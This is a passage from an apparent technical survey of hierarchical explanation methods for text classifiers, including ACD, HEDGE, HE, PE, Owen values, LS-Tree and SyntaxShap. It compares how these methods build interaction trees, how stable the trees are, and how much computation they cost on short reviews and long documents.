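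Chains may be common, because larger groups tend to have larger interactions. Suppose every pair of words in a 20-word text interacts by 0.1 and nothing else interacts. Two single words then have an interaction of 0.1, but a five-word group and a single word have an interaction of 0.5. After its first join, HE would therefore keep adding to the same group. HEDGE has a similar tendency, although it splits the text instead of joining words. Cutting one word off the end separates 19 pairs, with a total interaction of 1.9, while cutting the text in the middle separates 100 pairs, with a total of 10. HEDGE would therefore cut off a single word first. In both cases, the shape of the tree comes from the sizes of the groups, even though the classifier treats all pairs of words alike.

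### PE: joining by distance in a curved space

PE also joins groups from the bottom up and allows them to be scattered, but it combines the model's outputs with two kinds of distance between words. It computes these distances in a Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge. The distance of a point $x$ from the centre is $2\tanh^{-1}\lVert x\rVert$. A point halfway to the edge is 1.1 from the centre, one 90% of the way is 2.9, and one 99% of the way is 5.3. Trees fit well in this space because their number of branches also grows rapidly with depth.

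Chen and colleagues train two matrices that project BERT's word vectors into the ball. They place one point in the ball for each class and train the first matrix so that texts land near the point for their true class. The distance between two projected words then reflects how similar their meanings are with respect to the classes. They train the second matrix on the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences, so that a word's distance from the centre reflects its depth in the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on.

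The weight of joining words $j$ and $j'$ is

$$e_{jj'} = -\tilde\phi(j\vee j') + \alpha_1 d^{\text{sem}}_{jj'} + \tfrac12\alpha_2\big(d^{\text{syn}}_{j} + d^{\text{syn}}_{j'}\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi(j\vee j')$ is the pair's contribution to the predicted class, $d^{\text{sem}}_{jj'}$ is the distance in meaning, and $d^{\text{syn}}_j$ is the word's grammatical distance from the centre. The settings $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ control how much the distances count. The algorithm sorts all pairs by weight, joins the lowest-weight pair, and adds the new group to the queue.

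PE's leave-one-out shortcut, applied to a pair, gives the pair's occlusion score, so the first term doesn't measure an interaction. In "not very good", this score is 61 percentage points for "not" and "very", 28 for "not" and "good", and 11 for "very" and "good". With the distances switched off, PE would join "not" and "very" first, although they have the weakest interaction of the three pairs. Their score is high because removing both leaves only "good", which the model classifies as positive.

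The other two terms come from outside the classifier's outputs. Training on the true classes fits the first matrix to the associations between words and labels in the dataset, so those labels influence the tree even when the classifier has learned something else. This makes the tree more likely to look sensible but harder to read as a record of the model's behaviour.

Chen and colleagues present the procedure as building something like a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects all the points in a graph. A standard algorithm builds one by taking the shortest links in order and skipping those that connect points already linked. PE differs because the weights of new groups become known only after the joins that create them, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also offer a proof that the resulting tree minimises a cost from Sanjoy Dasgupta's work on clustering:

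$$C(T) = \sum_{j,j'} e_{jj'}\,\big|\text{leaves}(T[j\vee j'])\big|$$

The last factor is the number of words in the smallest group of the tree that contains both $j$ and $j'$. This cost works when $e$ measures similarity, because a low cost then requires similar words to meet in small groups. In PE, a low $e$ means that two words belong together, so minimising the cost has the opposite effect. Take three words whose pairs have weights 1, 2 and 3. Joining the pair with weight 1 first gives a cost of 2×1 + 3×2 + 3×3 = 17, while joining the pair with weight 3 first gives 2×3 + 3×1 + 3×2 = 15. The proof finds that joining the lowest-weight pair first is better because its three-word case omits part of the sum. PE's rule of joining that pair is still a reasonable heuristic, but the proof doesn't establish that it finds the best tree.

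### The explained class and the sign of an interaction

A fifth algorithm is useful for comparison because its inventors tested several of the choices above. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, join adjacent groups from the bottom up, but compare each interaction with the other effects nearby. For adjacent groups $a$ and $b$, with outer neighbours $a'$ and $b'$, they compute

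$$r(a,b) = \frac{|B_{ab}|}{|B_{ab}|+|B_{a'a}|+|B_{bb'}|+|\phi_a|+|\phi_b|}$$

where $B$ is an interaction based on Shapley values and $\phi$ is a group's own Shapley value. For two single words, $B$ equals the Shapley interaction index. In "not very good", the ratio is 0.7/2.32, or 0.30, for "very" and "good" and 0.4/3.70, or 0.11, for "not" and "very". The algorithm joins "very good" first, whichever class one explains.

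| Algorithm | Class explained | Two-word group in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| ACD | positive | very good |
| ACD | negative (predicted) | not very |
| HEDGE | positive | very good |
| HEDGE | negative (predicted) | not very |
| HE | either | not, good |
| HE, adjacent groups only | either | very good |
| Interaction trees (Zhang and colleagues) | either | very good |

The choice of class matters for ACD and HEDGE because both keep the sign of their scores. If HEDGE used the smallest absolute interaction instead, it would split off "good" for both classes. The two rows for HE differ because of the contiguity rule. A reader who sees only one of these trees can't tell which of its features come from the classifier and which come from such choices.

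Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the sign by building 2,048 functions of 11 yes/no variables with known structure. Half combine variables by AND within small groups and then combine the groups by OR, and the other half do the reverse. Two variables joined by AND have a second difference of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while two joined by OR have 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The table shows recall, the share of true groups that appear in the tree.

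| Method | AND within groups | OR within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Joining by signed interaction | 99.8% | 0% |
| HEDGE | 99.8% | 0% |
| Joining by absolute interaction | 61.3% | 61.2% |
| Interaction trees | 96.6% | 98.9% |

Random trees reached 27.8% on average. The methods that keep the sign find almost every AND group but no group of the other type, which supports Ju and colleagues' objection to signed measures. But taking absolute values isn't enough, since it loses more than a third of the AND groups that the signed methods find. A likely reason is that negative interactions between different groups then look as strong as positive ones within a group. Comparing each interaction with its surroundings works much better here.

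These functions are an extreme case, because every interaction in them comes from a pure AND or a pure OR. But reviews often repeat the same judgement in different words, which creates OR-like interactions, so the failure of signed methods is probably relevant to real text. Zhang and colleagues did this work before HE appeared. Their 61% for absolute interactions doesn't carry over directly to HE, because HE measures interactions in a different context and can join distant words.

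### Joining or splitting

Chen and colleagues report that a version of HEDGE that joins the pair of spans with the strongest interaction performed worse than splitting. They attribute this to errors in the interaction scores, which are larger at the bottom of the tree, where there are many spans. An algorithm that starts there bases its first decisions on the least reliable scores, and later joins build on those decisions.

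The argument makes sense for HEDGE's measure. In a 20-word text, the first join would use an index that leaves out 16 of the 18 other words, because HEDGE considers only two neighbouring spans. The first cut involves no other spans, so it needs no approximation. But the argument doesn't easily apply to HE with leave-one-out, which always keeps all the other words in place and needs the same few model outputs at every level.

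Splitting also makes irreversible decisions early. If the first cut separates two words that belong together, they can't share any group except the whole text. It is unclear in general whether a bad first cut does more harm than several bad early joins.

Chen and colleagues show this comparison for only one sentence, "a waste of good performance", and one LSTM. Joining brings "waste" and "good" into the same group only at the top of the tree, while splitting produces the span "waste of good" at an intermediate level. The example illustrates the argument well, but we can't tell from it how often either direction does better.

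A larger comparison by Zhang and colleagues points the other way. They took the highest-scoring span in each sentence and inserted its words at random positions in the rest of the sentence. If the span mattered as a phrase, the probability of the predicted class should fall. In all five models they tested, it fell more for spans from their joining algorithm than for HEDGE's spans. The two drops were similar for BERT (0.037 against 0.033) but very different for an LSTM (0.036 against 0.004).

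This comparison also changes the interaction measure and the span-scoring method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of direction. It uses a reimplementation of HEDGE. In the original HEDGE experiments on SST-2, the same kind of score was 0.124 for BERT and 0.020 for the LSTM, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. A better test would use one classifier and one interaction measure, and change only whether the algorithm joins or splits.

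### Should groups be adjacent?

Ju and colleagues give two arguments against the contiguity rule. The first is that the rule has no counterpart in a transformer's self-attention.

Although a transformer can use interactions between distant words, a trained model could still rely mostly on neighbours, because related words tend to be close together in ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues tested this on SST-2. At each of the first five joins, they checked whether any non-adjacent pair had a higher ratio than the adjacent pair their algorithm had chosen. The table shows how often this happened.

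| Join | BERT | ELMo | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| 2 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 13% |
| 3 | 0% | 12% | 2% | 19% |
| 4 | 3% | 15% | 7% | 15% |
| 5 | 3% | 16% | 7% | 14% |

ELMo is an older language model built from LSTMs, which leaves BERT as the only transformer in the table. BERT has the fewest violations, whereas we would expect it to have the most if self-attention made the contiguity rule a poor fit.

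The test is somewhat biased towards adjacent pairs. The ratio's denominator includes up to four neighbouring interactions for a non-adjacent pair, but at most two for an adjacent pair. This lowers the ratio for non-adjacent pairs, so the test misses some violations. It can still detect strong ones. In "not very good", the ratio for "not" and "good" is 3.1/7.25, or 0.43, which exceeds the 0.30 for "very" and "good", so the phrase would count as a violation.

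The second, stronger argument is that many tasks require the model to combine distant parts of the input. In tasks with two sentences, nearly every relevant pair of words across the sentences is non-adjacent. If one word is third in the input and its counterpart is fourteenth, the smallest span that contains both has 12 words, most of which may be irrelevant. In one example in the preprint, HE forms the groups "don't know" and "know exactly", then joins them into a group that a tree of spans couldn't isolate. The joined group supports the model's prediction that the two sentences contradict each other.

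Ju and colleagues argue that sentiment classification needs distant groups too. In their example, "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring", HE joins "courage" with "is inspiring". They also report that HE does better without the contiguity rule than with it in a word-removal test. That test and the one by Zhang and colleagues measure different things, so both results can be right. In a short review, the strongest interactions may usually be between neighbouring words, while the occasional distant one still helps to identify the words that matter.

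The rule is worth keeping mainly because it makes the result easier to read. A reader can check "very good" at a glance, but a group of eight words scattered over a long sentence is hard to interpret, even if it accurately reflects the model.

Joining only adjacent groups also reduces the number of candidates. For 20 words, HE calculates 190 interactions before its first join and 361 in total. With the rule, it would need 19 before the first join and at most 54 in total. Without the rule, the number of possible binary trees rises from about 1.8 billion to about $8.2\times10^{21}$. With more candidates, noise in the scores is more likely to make an unimportant pair look like the strongest one, which is a particular concern for measures based on sampling.

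The contiguity rule seems a reasonable default for a single short review. It is much harder to defend for sentence pairs, because it rules out the combinations of words that the task is about.

### What a binary tree leaves out

All of these trees are nested, so any two groups either have no words in common or one contains the other. "Very good" and "not good" share a word, so they can't both appear in a tree for "not very good". But "good" interacts with both of the other words in the model, with a Shapley interaction index of 0.7 for "very" and "good" and −3.1 for "not" and "good".

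The excluded interaction still counts towards the total. Zhang and colleagues show that the interaction of a whole group is the sum of the interactions at its own join and all the joins below it. For "not very good", this total is the margin of −1.0 minus the sum of the isolated scores, 1.7, which gives −2.7. Each tree divides that total differently among its joins.

| First join | Interaction at the first join | Interaction at the second join |
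|---|---|---|
| very, good | 0.7 | −3.4 |
| not, very | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| not, good | −3.1 | 0.4 |

The first tree shows that "not" interacts strongly with "very good" but not that most of this effect involves "good" alone. Showing this requires a second tree or a list of pairs next to the tree. The problem grows with the length of the text, since 20 words form 190 pairs but a binary tree has only 19 joins.

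Binary trees also force every group to have exactly two parts. In the earlier example of "phoned it in", the three words have an effect only together, but the tree must still join two of them first. The resulting group, such as "phoned it", has a margin of 0 and no meaning to the model. Zhang and colleagues had this problem in their test with AND and OR. The true groups could have more than two parts, so a binary tree had to contain extra groups, and no method could get a perfect score on a measure that penalises them.

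The algorithms don't revise their decisions either. Suppose a joining algorithm has combined "good" with "performance" in "a waste of good performance", and the interaction between "waste" and "good" turns out to matter more. The algorithm can't separate "good" from "performance" again, so any group that contains "waste" and "good" must also contain "performance". An algorithm could keep several partial trees at each step and discard the weaker ones later, but this would take more runs of the classifier and require a way to compare whole trees. PE's cost function is an attempt at such a comparison, though it has the wrong sign for PE's weights.

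### How stable are the trees?

Because early decisions are final, a small change in the scores can produce a very different tree. When HE is limited to adjacent groups, it joins "very good" first because 1.2 is greater than 1.0. If the margin of "not very" were −0.4 instead of −0.6, the interaction of "very" and "good" would fall to 0.8, and HE would join "not very" first. That difference in margin is about five percentage points in one of the model's outputs, and a different stand-in for the missing word could easily cause it.

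Singh and colleagues tested the stability of ACD's hierarchies, but on MNIST images of handwritten digits. They used five kinds of adversarial attack, which alter an image slightly to change the classifier's prediction. For each image, they ranked the pixels by the order in which they entered the hierarchy, and compared the rankings before and after the attack. The average correlation over 100 predictions was between 0.59 and 0.76, depending on the attack. When they used occlusion scores in the same algorithm, it was only 0.13 to 0.26.

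This is good evidence that the scoring method matters a lot for stability on these images. It is weaker evidence about the groups, because four words could enter in the same order in a tree that adds them one by one and in a tree that forms two pairs and then joins them. The result also may not transfer to text, where replacing one word changes the input much more than slightly altering a few pixels does.

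Some of the instability comes from random sampling. Zhang and colleagues computed the Shapley values for each sentence twice and measured how much the results differed. The values became stable with at least 1,000 samples, but BERT had larger differences and errors than the other models, so it needed more samples. Stable values make a stable tree more likely, but the tree can still change when two candidates are nearly tied.

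Trees built from LIME scores are probably also sensitive to small changes in the text. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) describes XAIFooler, an attack that makes small edits to a text to alter LIME's explanation while largely preserving the meaning. These edits changed the explanations considerably more than LIME's own random variation did. In one hate-speech example, "thinking" moved from fifth place to first in LIME's ranking, and "liberals" fell from first to second. Ordinary edits would probably have less effect, since the attack searches for harmful ones. The attack targets word rankings rather than trees, but HE with LIME computes its interactions from changes in the same kind of scores, so its trees are unlikely to be more stable than the rankings.

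Changing a setting can change the tree even when the text and the classifier stay the same. Chen and colleagues compare two PE trees for the question "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?" With $\alpha_2 = 0.5$, the third level has a group with "center", "temperature", "the" and "earth". With $\alpha_2 = 0$, that group has a second "the" instead of "center". They take this difference as a sign that grammatical information makes the explanation more convincing.

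The papers that introduce ACD, HEDGE, HE and PE don't report how much their trees change when someone rephrases a review or repeats the sampling. Cophenetic correlation, a measure from cluster analysis, is suitable for this. It takes the level at which each pair of items first shares a group and correlates these levels between two trees. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses it to compare cluster trees, though not trees of words. Identical trees have a correlation of 1. If we number the joins 1 and 2, any two different trees for "not very good" have a correlation of −0.5. Applied to paraphrases that leave the classifier's output nearly unchanged, the measure would separate stable trees from accidental ones, with little computation beyond building the extra trees.

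## Using a tree chosen before scoring

A parser can supply the tree before the classifier runs. It would normally divide "not very good" into "not" and "very good", and the explanation method then only has to score those phrases, so noise in the scores can't change the groups. For longer inputs, the layout can supply the tree instead. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) uses documents, sentences and words as its groups.

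### Scoring the phrases of a parse tree

On SST-2, Jin and colleagues compute a SOC or SCD score for each phrase in the parse tree that comes with the review. They use ACD's joining algorithm only for a dataset without parse trees. Their phrase results on SST-2 therefore test the scores but not a method for building trees.

*GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) runs a parser first and then estimates Shapley values at each level of the parse tree. It treats every phrase at a level as one unit, so the classifier receives the whole phrase or none of it. For "not very good", the word-level scores are −2.22 for "not", 0.38 for "very" and 0.83 for "good". One level up, "not" gets −2.25 and "very good" gets 1.25, slightly more than the 1.21 that "very" and "good" add up to at the word level.

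GrammarSHAP took 183 seconds per text on a laptop, compared with 3,554 seconds for a baseline that estimates Shapley values for single words and adds them up along the parse. But GrammarSHAP also replaces words with mask tokens, while the baseline draws replacements from other texts. Mosca and colleagues credit this change with a 60-fold speed-up, which is more than the total difference of about 19-fold.

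The stand-in also confounds Mosca and colleagues' comparison of quality, which they make by looking at examples. In those examples, GrammarSHAP finds favourable phrases in unfavourable reviews and the baseline doesn't. Their paper lists the baseline's one-sidedness among the problems that mask tokens are meant to solve, so the examples don't show that the parse helped.

### The Owen value

The Owen value, the version of the Shapley value for preset groups, makes the levels agree. *Agents that Matter* (2026) describes it as an average over two orders: the order in which the groups join and the order in which the members of a group join. Once one word of a group has joined, the rest of that group must follow before any other word can. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) gives the formula for a word $i$ in group $B_k$, written here with $v$:

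$$\sum_{R\subseteq M\setminus\{B_k\}}\ \sum_{T\subseteq B_k\setminus\{i\}}\frac{v(Q\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(Q\cup T)}{|M|\,|B_k|\,\binom{|M|-1}{|R|}\binom{|B_k|-1}{|T|}}$$

where $M$ is the set of groups, $R$ is the set of other groups that have already joined, $Q$ contains all their words, and $T$ contains the words of $B_k$ that joined before $i$.

Suppose the groups are "not" and "very good". Adding "not" changes the margin by −0.5 if it joins first and by −4.0 if it joins second, so its score is the average, −2.25. "Very good" adds 3.0 if it joins first and −0.5 if it joins second, so its score is 1.25. To divide the 1.25 between "very" and "good", we average what "very" adds in four equally likely cases: 0.2 to an empty text, 1.0 to "good", −0.1 to "not" and 0.5 to "not good". "Very" therefore gets 0.40, and "good" gets the remaining 0.85.

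| Groups | Group scores | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "very good" | −2.25 and 1.25 | −2.25 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| "not good" and "very" | −1.35 and 0.35 | −2.20 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| "not very" and "good" | −1.80 and 0.80 | −2.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| none (Shapley value) | | −2.22 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

Here, the choice of tree changes a single word's score by at most 0.05. With three words, a word's Shapley value is exactly the average of its scores over the three trees.

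The effect can be much larger when words are redundant. Suppose a review contains "superb", "wonderful" and "brilliant", and the margin is 3.0 whenever at least one of them is present. Each word has a Shapley value of 1.0. If the tree puts "superb" in one group and the other two in another, the Owen values are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. "Superb" now looks twice as important as "wonderful", although the classifier treats all three words identically.

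In each row of the table, the word scores add up to their group's score and the group scores add up to the margin of −1.0, so a reader can account for the whole prediction. SOC and HEDGE scores don't add up this way. However, the reader can't see the interactions from these sums. A tree of isolated scores shows the reversal as a fall from 3.0 to −1.0, but the Owen tree doesn't show it because each group's score is the sum of its parts' scores.

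A word-counting model with weights of −2.25, 0.40 and 0.85 has no interactions, yet it would produce the same Owen tree as the first row. So an Owen tree divides up a prediction well, but it needs interaction scores next to it to show how the phrases combine.

### The partition explainer

The best-known implementation is the partition explainer in SHAP, a widely used software library for explanations based on Shapley values. The comparison with LIME-LLM called it Partition SHAP. According to its documentation, it works recursively through a hierarchy of features. Enouen and colleagues note that this extension of the Owen value to many levels is sometimes called the Owen-Winter value. The same rule applies at every split. As *ShapBPT* (2026) explains for images, the calculation uses only combinations that keep the groups in other branches whole.

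If users don't supply their own tree, the explainer takes one from SHAP's text masker, whose clustering function receives only the text. The tree therefore doesn't depend on the classifier's outputs, and two classifiers that share a tokenizer get the same tree for a given text. *SCAR* also uses the SHAP library to compute its Owen values.

Because other branches stay whole, the altered texts lose complete phrases more often than scattered words, which should make them more like the texts the classifier was trained on. A group's score also doesn't depend on the model's output when the group is split. The 1.25 for "very good" would stay the same whatever margins the model gave to "very" and "good" separately.

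The restriction also makes the calculation faster if the tree is balanced. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer* tutorial, the computation needed for exact Owen values on such a tree grows with the square of the number of features, whereas for exact Shapley values it doubles with each added feature. For 16 words, a balanced binary tree requires 172 versions of the text instead of 65,536. But if the tree splits off one word at a time, the exact calculation requires all 65,536. Parses of English sentences are often lopsided, so a grammatical tree can lose much of the speedup.

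In practice, users limit the number of runs. SHAP's *Partition explainer* tutorial says the algorithm will then often leave credit on a group instead of dividing it among the members, and argues that this works well for text because a run of adjacent words is a sensible unit. Leaving credit on groups may also explain why Mosca and colleagues found the partition explainer too coarse to identify contributions within sentences, though it was fast, at 2 seconds per text.

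### LS-Tree: fitting word scores to the parse

Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, start from the outputs for the phrases. They run the classifier once on each phrase of a parse tree, with padding in place of all other words, and look for word scores $\psi_i$ whose sums come as close as possible to these outputs:

$$\min_{\psi}\ \sum_{S\in\mathcal{P}}\Big[v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\psi_i\Big]^2$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of phrases in the tree. Chen and Jordan use the log probability of a class, but the margin works for illustration. The parse of "not very good" has five phrases, with margins of −0.5, 0.2, 2.0, 3.0 and −1.0. The best-fitting scores are −1.71 for "not", 0.06 for "very" and 1.86 for "good". They add up to 0.21, so the fit gets even the sign of the prediction wrong.

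LS-Tree uses this misfit to measure interactions. It fits the word scores with and without a phrase, leaving out all larger phrases that contain it, and records how much the scores change. With only the single words in the fit, "very" and "good" score 0.2 and 2.0. Including "very good" raises each by 0.27, which gives an interaction of 0.53. Including the whole phrase then lowers the three word scores by 2.02 in total. These two interactions have the same signs and order of size as the second differences, 0.8 and −3.5. The method needs one run for each word and phrase in the tree and one for the empty text, so a 20-word review with a binary parse takes 40 runs.

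Chen and Jordan justify the word scores with a theorem that links them to the Banzhaf value, which gives all coalitions equal weight, according to *Dimensions of Power* (2026). This equal average over contexts gave −2.2, 0.4 and 0.85 for the three words. But the link requires a constant term in the fit, and the formula as printed has none. Fitting all eight sets of words without a constant gives scores of −1.86, 0.74 and 1.19. So LS-Tree's word scores are better understood as a summary of how the classifier treats the phrases than as fair shares of the prediction.

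The main benefit of a fixed tree is that every classifier is scored on the same phrases. Chen and Jordan compared three networks with a linear word-counting model on SST (the sentiment treebank) and two other review datasets. On SST, the average correlation between the LS-Tree scores and the linear model's weights was 0.59 for a CNN, 0.58 for an LSTM and 0.47 for BERT. BERT also had the lowest correlation on the other two datasets, and Chen and Jordan conclude that it is the most nonlinear of the three. Part of the gap may come from the padding, though, since BERT's outputs for isolated words also agreed poorly with a linear model in tests by Jin and colleagues.

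They also propose using the interaction scores to detect overfitting. When a network begins to overfit, the variance of its scores differs between training and test texts. A statistical test on 300 texts of each kind can detect this difference without labels.

### Do classifiers combine words along grammatical lines?

A parse tree can only show interactions between phrases that the grammar puts together. If a classifier treats "waste of good" as a unit, as the HEDGE tree suggested, a parse tree won't show it.

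Some evidence supports the assumption. *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020) measured how strongly pairs of words depend on each other in LSTM language models. The dependence was generally weaker for words further apart in the grammatical structure, even among pairs the same number of words apart. But distance in the text was the main factor, so a tree that only joined neighbouring words might capture much of the same structure.

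The fit may also vary by model type. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) compared BERT, which predicts masked words, with GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and found that their interactions differ especially in how they respond to syntax. This weakens the case for comparing models on one tree, because the tree may suit one model better. But both studies examined language models, and a network trained to sort reviews into two classes may need less grammar.

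Chen and Jordan's evidence comes from classifiers. For words that signal a contrast, they compared the interaction score of the phrase directly above each word with the average score over all phrases and words. A value of 1 in the table means the score equals the average on SST.

| Part of the tree | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase directly above "not" | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| "not" alone | 4.59 | 2.58 | 4.38 |
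| Phrase directly above "but" | 1.69 | 1.50 | 2.15 |
| "but" alone | 1.44 | 0.45 | 1.76 |

All three networks have above-average interactions where "not" and "but" attach in the parse tree. "Not" also has high scores alone, which suggests that the networks treat the word itself as a sign of sentiment. Perhaps this is because it is more common in one class, as Chen and Jordan propose.

In three Yelp reviews with the word "while", BERT's score was 2.17 where the word marked a contrast and below 0.1 where it referred to time. Chen and Jordan say the same pattern holds for the other networks, but their LSTM scored 1.76, well above average, for one of the uses about time. These results show that interactions occur at grammatical joins. To show that a grammatical tree is a better guide than some other tree, one would have to compute the same scores on random trees over the same sentences.

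*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) comes closer to such a comparison, though for next-word prediction instead of classification. It uses a dependency tree and adds a word only to certain sets of words at its own level or higher. If "not" and "very" both depend on "good", "good" scores 2.0, its effect on an empty text. "Not" scores −2.67, the average of its effects on an empty text, on "good" and on "very good". "Very" scores 0.57. The scores total −0.10 instead of −1.0 because, when the sets are restricted, they no longer have to add up to the prediction as Shapley values do.

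The test of the scores kept only the top-scored half of the words and measured how far the probabilities of the ten most likely next words fell. A smaller drop indicates better scores.

| Method | GPT-2, general statements | GPT-2, stories | Mistral 7B, general statements | Mistral 7B, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.578 | 0.576 | 0.687 | 0.657 |
| Partition explainer | 0.550 | 0.542 | 0.687 | 0.661 |
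| Shapley values without grammar | 0.518 | 0.517 | not run | not run |
| SyntaxShap | 0.512 | 0.497 | 0.615 | 0.590 |

SyntaxShap does best, and Amara and colleagues conclude that coalitions based on syntax give more faithful explanations. But on GPT-2, Shapley values computed without grammar achieve most of the same improvement over random scores. SyntaxShap also uses only each word's depth in the tree, not which branch it belongs to, so its success is weak evidence about whether phrases are the right units. The partition explainer, which relies on a fixed tree of adjacent words, is no better than random on Mistral.

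Using a text's layout to build the tree involves a similar assumption on a larger scale. For reviews with several sentences, Chen and Jordan parse each sentence separately and don't consider interactions between sentences. This would miss the most important interaction in "I wanted to love this film. I didn't." An Owen value for "love" would include the effect of the second sentence only as a whole, so it couldn't show that "didn't" was responsible.

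Parser errors add to the problem. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that their parser sometimes produces questionable links and is less accurate outside English. They recommend their method only for English sentences with simple grammar, but they don't measure how much parser errors change the scores. In the running example, a parser that wrongly grouped "not very" would change the scores from −2.25 and 1.25 to −1.80 and 0.80, and readers couldn't detect the mistake from the explanation. Reviews full of fragments and slang are likely to cause more of these errors than edited prose. Running two parsers on the same reviews and comparing the scores where their trees disagree would give a first estimate of how much the errors matter.

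## Running the methods on long texts and large models

The tree methods run the classifier many times for each text they explain. This usually takes seconds for a 20-word review and a model the size of BERT, but the number of runs largely determines which methods are usable for a page of text or a model with billions of parameters.

### Counting classifier runs

The counts below follow from the algorithms as described so far.

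| Method | 20 words | 500 words | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACD | 39 to 210 | 999 to 125,250 | Scoring a group costs about one run. The lower figure is one score per node of a binary tree, the higher one score for every span. |
| HEDGE | up to 3,079 | up to 2.0 million | 16 runs for each gap at each step with no outputs stored, plus one run per span in the tree |
| SOC | 1,560 | 39,960 | The tree already exists, and each group takes 40 runs |
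| HE with leave-one-out | 382 | 249,502 | The program stores every output and never repeats a run |
| HE with LIME | 2,000 | 2,000 | The same 2,000 altered texts serve for every interaction |

At 100 runs a second, HE with leave-one-out would take about 4 seconds for the sentence and 42 minutes for the document. HEDGE would take up to half a minute for the sentence and up to five and a half hours for the document. The document is 25 times as long as the sentence, but HE needs about 650 times as many runs for it, while SOC needs 26 times as many.

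SOC scales better because its run count starts from a tree that a parser has already supplied. HEDGE and HE have to find their groups, which takes many more runs than scoring them. For 20 words, HEDGE needs 39 runs to score the spans in its tree but up to 3,040 to choose the cuts.

Describing HEDGE's cost as linear can therefore mislead. In their paper on PE, Chen and colleagues list its scoring cost as proportional to the length of the text times the number of samples, and separately list a tree-building cost that grows with the cube of the length. Enouen and colleagues describe the search over splits as linear, which is right for a single cut, since a 20-word span has 19 gaps. But the full tree takes 19 cuts, and checking every remaining gap before each cut adds up to 190 checks. A program can avoid many of the model runs by storing outputs, because the outputs for the undivided span are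 the same at every gap in it.

Ju and colleagues acknowledge that HE needs about $n^2$ attribution scores for a text of $n$ words. Because of the computation required, they tested it on only 1,000 examples of their sentence-pair task, even though their classifier was the relatively small BERT-base. In the preprint they also warn that using LIME would require new samples for every interaction. A 20-word text has 361 interactions, so drawing 2,000 altered texts for each would take at least 722,000 runs, compared with 2,000 if one set is reused.

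The figure of 2,000 for the long document is misleading, though. After HE removes a word, LIME must estimate 499 coefficients from the approximately 1,000 altered texts that remain. The estimates would be very noisy, and a user would probably need many more samples.

### Measured times

Chen and colleagues report that PE builds trees about twice as fast as SOC and six times as fast as HE with LIME, but the times in their table for Yelp reviews give ratios of about 3.4 and 9.1. They list average lengths of 256 for Yelp and 64 for both of their other datasets, though these round numbers look more like the lengths to which they cut or padded the texts. It is also unclear which hardware they used, since they report one RTX 3090 graphics card in the main text and one A800 in the appendix.

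The number of classifier runs doesn't explain the measured order. If PE scores each pair of groups with its own run, a text of 256 words takes about 65,000 runs, against 20,000 for SOC. SOC is probably slow partly because it also has to generate replacement words with a language model, which the count leaves out. The time probably also depends on how well each program groups its runs, since a graphics card can process many altered texts at once. PE also has to train its two projection matrices before it explains any text. The reported ratios are therefore a rough guide for BERT on one machine, and they could change a good deal for a larger model.

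Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models*, argue that users may stop using explanations that take too long. Their method, HETSG, finds an important position in the text and then determines the direction in which that position interacts, which avoids going through all word interactions. They report that it was faster than all the methods they compared it with, on six datasets and three models, and competitive in quality. If "direction" means a choice between the left and right neighbour, the method would compare only two candidates for each join, but it would miss the distant pairs that HE was designed to find.

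### From paragraphs to words

Another approach for long documents is to use the layout as the upper part of the tree and examine only the promising branches. MExGen does this, working from paragraphs down to words. AttriBoT (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) also does this to find the parts of a document that influenced a language model's answer.

AttriBoT first scores each paragraph by removing only that paragraph and measuring how much the log probability of the model's original answer falls. It keeps a fixed fraction of the paragraphs, those with the highest scores, and joins them into a shorter document. With ten paragraphs and a fraction of 0.2, it would keep two. It then scores each sentence in the shorter document in the same way.

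We can add a level for words and apply the procedure to the 500-word document. Suppose the document has five paragraphs, each with five sentences of 20 words, and we keep one paragraph and then one sentence within it.

| Step | Texts the model reads | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Score the paragraphs | The full document, then the document without each paragraph | 6 |
| Score the sentences | The kept paragraph, then the paragraph without each sentence | 6 |
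| Score the words | The kept sentence, then the sentence without each word | 21 |

This takes 33 runs, compared with 501 for removing every word from the full document. The later runs also take less compute because the texts are shorter. Using HE for the last step would give a full interaction tree for the most important sentence after 394 runs in total, instead of 249,502 for the whole document.

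For sentence scores alone, Liu and colleagues calculate the saving from the amount of text the model has to read. With 50 sentences in ten paragraphs, removing each sentence in turn from the full document means reading 50 × 49 = 2,450 sentences. With the two-step procedure and two kept paragraphs, the model reads 10 × 45 sentences and then 10 × 9, or 540 in total, about 4.5 times fewer. For very long documents, the saving approaches the number of sentences per paragraph if the number of kept paragraphs stays fixed.

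*TextGenSHAP* applies Owen-Winter values to a similar hierarchy, with passages at the top. Enouen and colleagues add the passages to an empty input in many random orders and score each passage by how the model's answer changes. In the next round of random orders, they add the passages that scored above a threshold piece by piece, and every other passage as a whole.

The discarded parts therefore stay in the calculation, whereas AttriBoT deletes them. AttriBoT's sentence scores reflect how the model processes a shortened document, which may differ from how it processes the original.

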